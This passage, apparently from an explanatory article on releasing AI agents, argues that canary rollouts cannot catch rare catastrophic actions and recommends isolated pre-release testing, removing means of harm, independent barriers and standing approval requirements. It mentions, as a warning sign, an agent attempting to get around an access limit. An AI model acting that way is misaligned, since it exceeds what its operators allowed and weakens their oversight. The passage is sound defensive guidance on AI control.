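A canary gives little protection if a single action could cause a catastrophe, such as disabling a hospital's systems or helping somebody make a biological weapon. If such an event had a one-in-a-million chance per conversation, there would be about a 0.2% chance of seeing it in the refund agent's 2,200 canary conversations, and the canary would detect it only after it had happened. At full traffic, it would happen about once every 50 days.

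The decision therefore has to rest on evidence that can be gathered without the harm occurring. Testers can look for earlier steps towards it in an isolated environment, such as attempts to get around an access limit, and a fixed pass rule can block the release if they find any. A clean result still can't show that the rate is as low as one in a million, so the developer also has to remove the agent's means of causing the harm or put an independent barrier in the way. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, and always requiring approval for some actions, however good the agent's record becomes. The canary can start once those safeguards are in place, and is then used to find ordinary faults.
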